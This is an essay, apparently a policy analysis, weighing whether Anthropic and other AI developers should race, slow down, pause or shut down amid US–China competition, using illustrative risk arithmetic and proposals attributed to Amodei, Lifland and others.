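In one small example, the Defense Department's break with Anthropic left the American military with suppliers that had agreed to looser terms, though no criminal or hostile state gained a model from it. If that is typical, a careful developer's departure mainly lowers the standard of care among the companies that remain.

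How much a slowdown matters depends on how different the companies are. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives an example in which developing AI quickly has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and only 60% if anyone else in the race does. He argues that stopping alone would then be a bad bet for Anthropic.

The example overstates the benefit of Anthropic staying in the race, because staying doesn't guarantee winning. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are equally likely to build the decisive system, and the risk of disaster is 20% if Anthropic builds it and 40% if either of the others does. The overall risk is then about 33% with Anthropic in the race and 40% without it, so its presence lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, not 20.

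Even that benefit could disappear, because Anthropic also makes the others hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic left and the two remaining companies took more time, their risk might fall. A fall from 40% to 33% would mean that Anthropic's presence made no difference. If the risk fell further, Anthropic would be doing harm by staying.

These numbers are invented, and any real estimate would come mostly from the companies' own employees. Each company can do the same calculation and assign itself the 20% risk.

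### Continue, slow down, pause or shut down?

Some people think American developers should continue at full speed because any slowdown helps China. That makes sense if the American lead is very short and a Chinese lead would be a disaster. Bauschard finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A larger problem is that people who hold this view want to keep the American lead and never use any of it for safety work.

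Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead, while making it harder for China to catch up. On December 6 he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that both should join a global, verifiable pause that included China. He called the chances of such a pause "very low" and the chances of it lasting long even lower, but wrote that "we should try".

A week earlier, he had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and said that authoritarian states must not build it first. He now says plainly that a joint pause would be worth having. The two statements are consistent if he was earlier thinking of a pause that left China free to continue.

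He considers a global slowdown more realistic. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes his account of how it might happen. Democracies would regulate the speed of their own developers. Chip controls, better security at AI companies and measures against distillation would slow China enough to make this feasible. China would also hold back somewhat because AI is a political threat to the Communist Party, as Chinese technology companies once were. The two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as a ban on the most horrific military uses.

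Amodei hopes to delay rivals without needing their agreement. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of restraining China. But Congress, the White House and Beijing each control parts of the plan. Some parts also work against one another, because if the Chinese government sees chip controls as an attempt to keep China down, it may be less willing to negotiate or to slow its own companies.

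The AI Futures Project would reverse the order. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume, going as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China by other means.

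The fallback makes this proposal much less reckless than critics of a pause might assume, but the developer would still lose some of its lead while it waits. If the United States is six months ahead and stops completely for four months of talks that fail, its lead shrinks to two months, or to four if China's companies depend on American work and slow to half speed. China could also drag out the talks to catch up, so a pause of this kind would need a deadline. Karnofsky argues that an offer of a draw is most believable when it comes from the side that is winning. That is a reason to make the offer early, while the United States still leads, and to avoid giving up much of that lead before China has agreed to anything.

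Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what a slowdown should limit. Amodei would let governments block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge safety well enough and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but it is easier for an inspector to count chips than to decide whether a safety argument is sound.

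A company could also shut itself down to warn others about the risks of AI. Outsiders would have to take the warning seriously, because a company is unlikely to give up such a valuable business over risks it doesn't believe in. Williams and Freund think that even a pause could have shown that Anthropic considered the risks serious and could have pushed others to act. A company that shut down would lose its influence over the rest of the industry, though, and could give this warning only once.

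The three-company example gives an idea of how well the signal would have to work. Suppose an international agreement would cut the risk of disaster to 5%, and there is no chance of one unless Anthropic closes. Closing raises the risk by about seven points if nothing else changes, so it lowers the overall risk only if it makes the agreement at least 19% likely. Karnofsky thinks that in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped would mostly have looked foolish. A shutdown just after an accident that frightened the public might be much more likely to lead to an agreement, as long as it came before rivals had promised that the same thing could never happen to them.

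Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That condition is harder to meet than Lifland's, because someone could believe that safe AI is possible and still think nobody will manage it at the present speed.

### Does the argument suit the people who make it?

Karpf objects that the people who say careful developers must stay in front are the ones who profit from being there. In February, the capability-gap argument gave Anthropic a reason to drop its promise to pause, and nine months later the company raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The financial incentive probably affected how convincing the argument looked to people inside the company.

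The call to slow down could also benefit Anthropic. If every company runs at half speed, a rival that is three months behind needs six months to cover the same ground, so the leader stays ahead for longer. Investors didn't obviously see the delay as a serious sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though they may have risen for other reasons.

The best reply is that people often benefit from believing true things. A doctor who recommends an operation earns money from it, but the patient may still need it. A sensible patient would get a second opinion and check whether the doctor ever recommends anything less profitable.

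By that test, Anthropic does better than a company that only wanted an excuse. It invited METR, whose researchers published the uncomfortable finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. In November, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, both before release and inside the company. His request answers much of Williams and Freund's complaint that the company wasn't campaigning for the rules its argument required. Anthropic also said publicly that the whole industry, itself included, was moving too fast, which a company that only wanted to go faster would have had little reason to do.

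But Anthropic still decides for itself when the danger from rivals justifies carrying on. METR's 2023 advice was better on this point, because a company using the exception would have had to admit to its government that its own work was unsafe. A regulator could then ask for the evidence, compare it with other companies' reports, and order all the companies to slow down.
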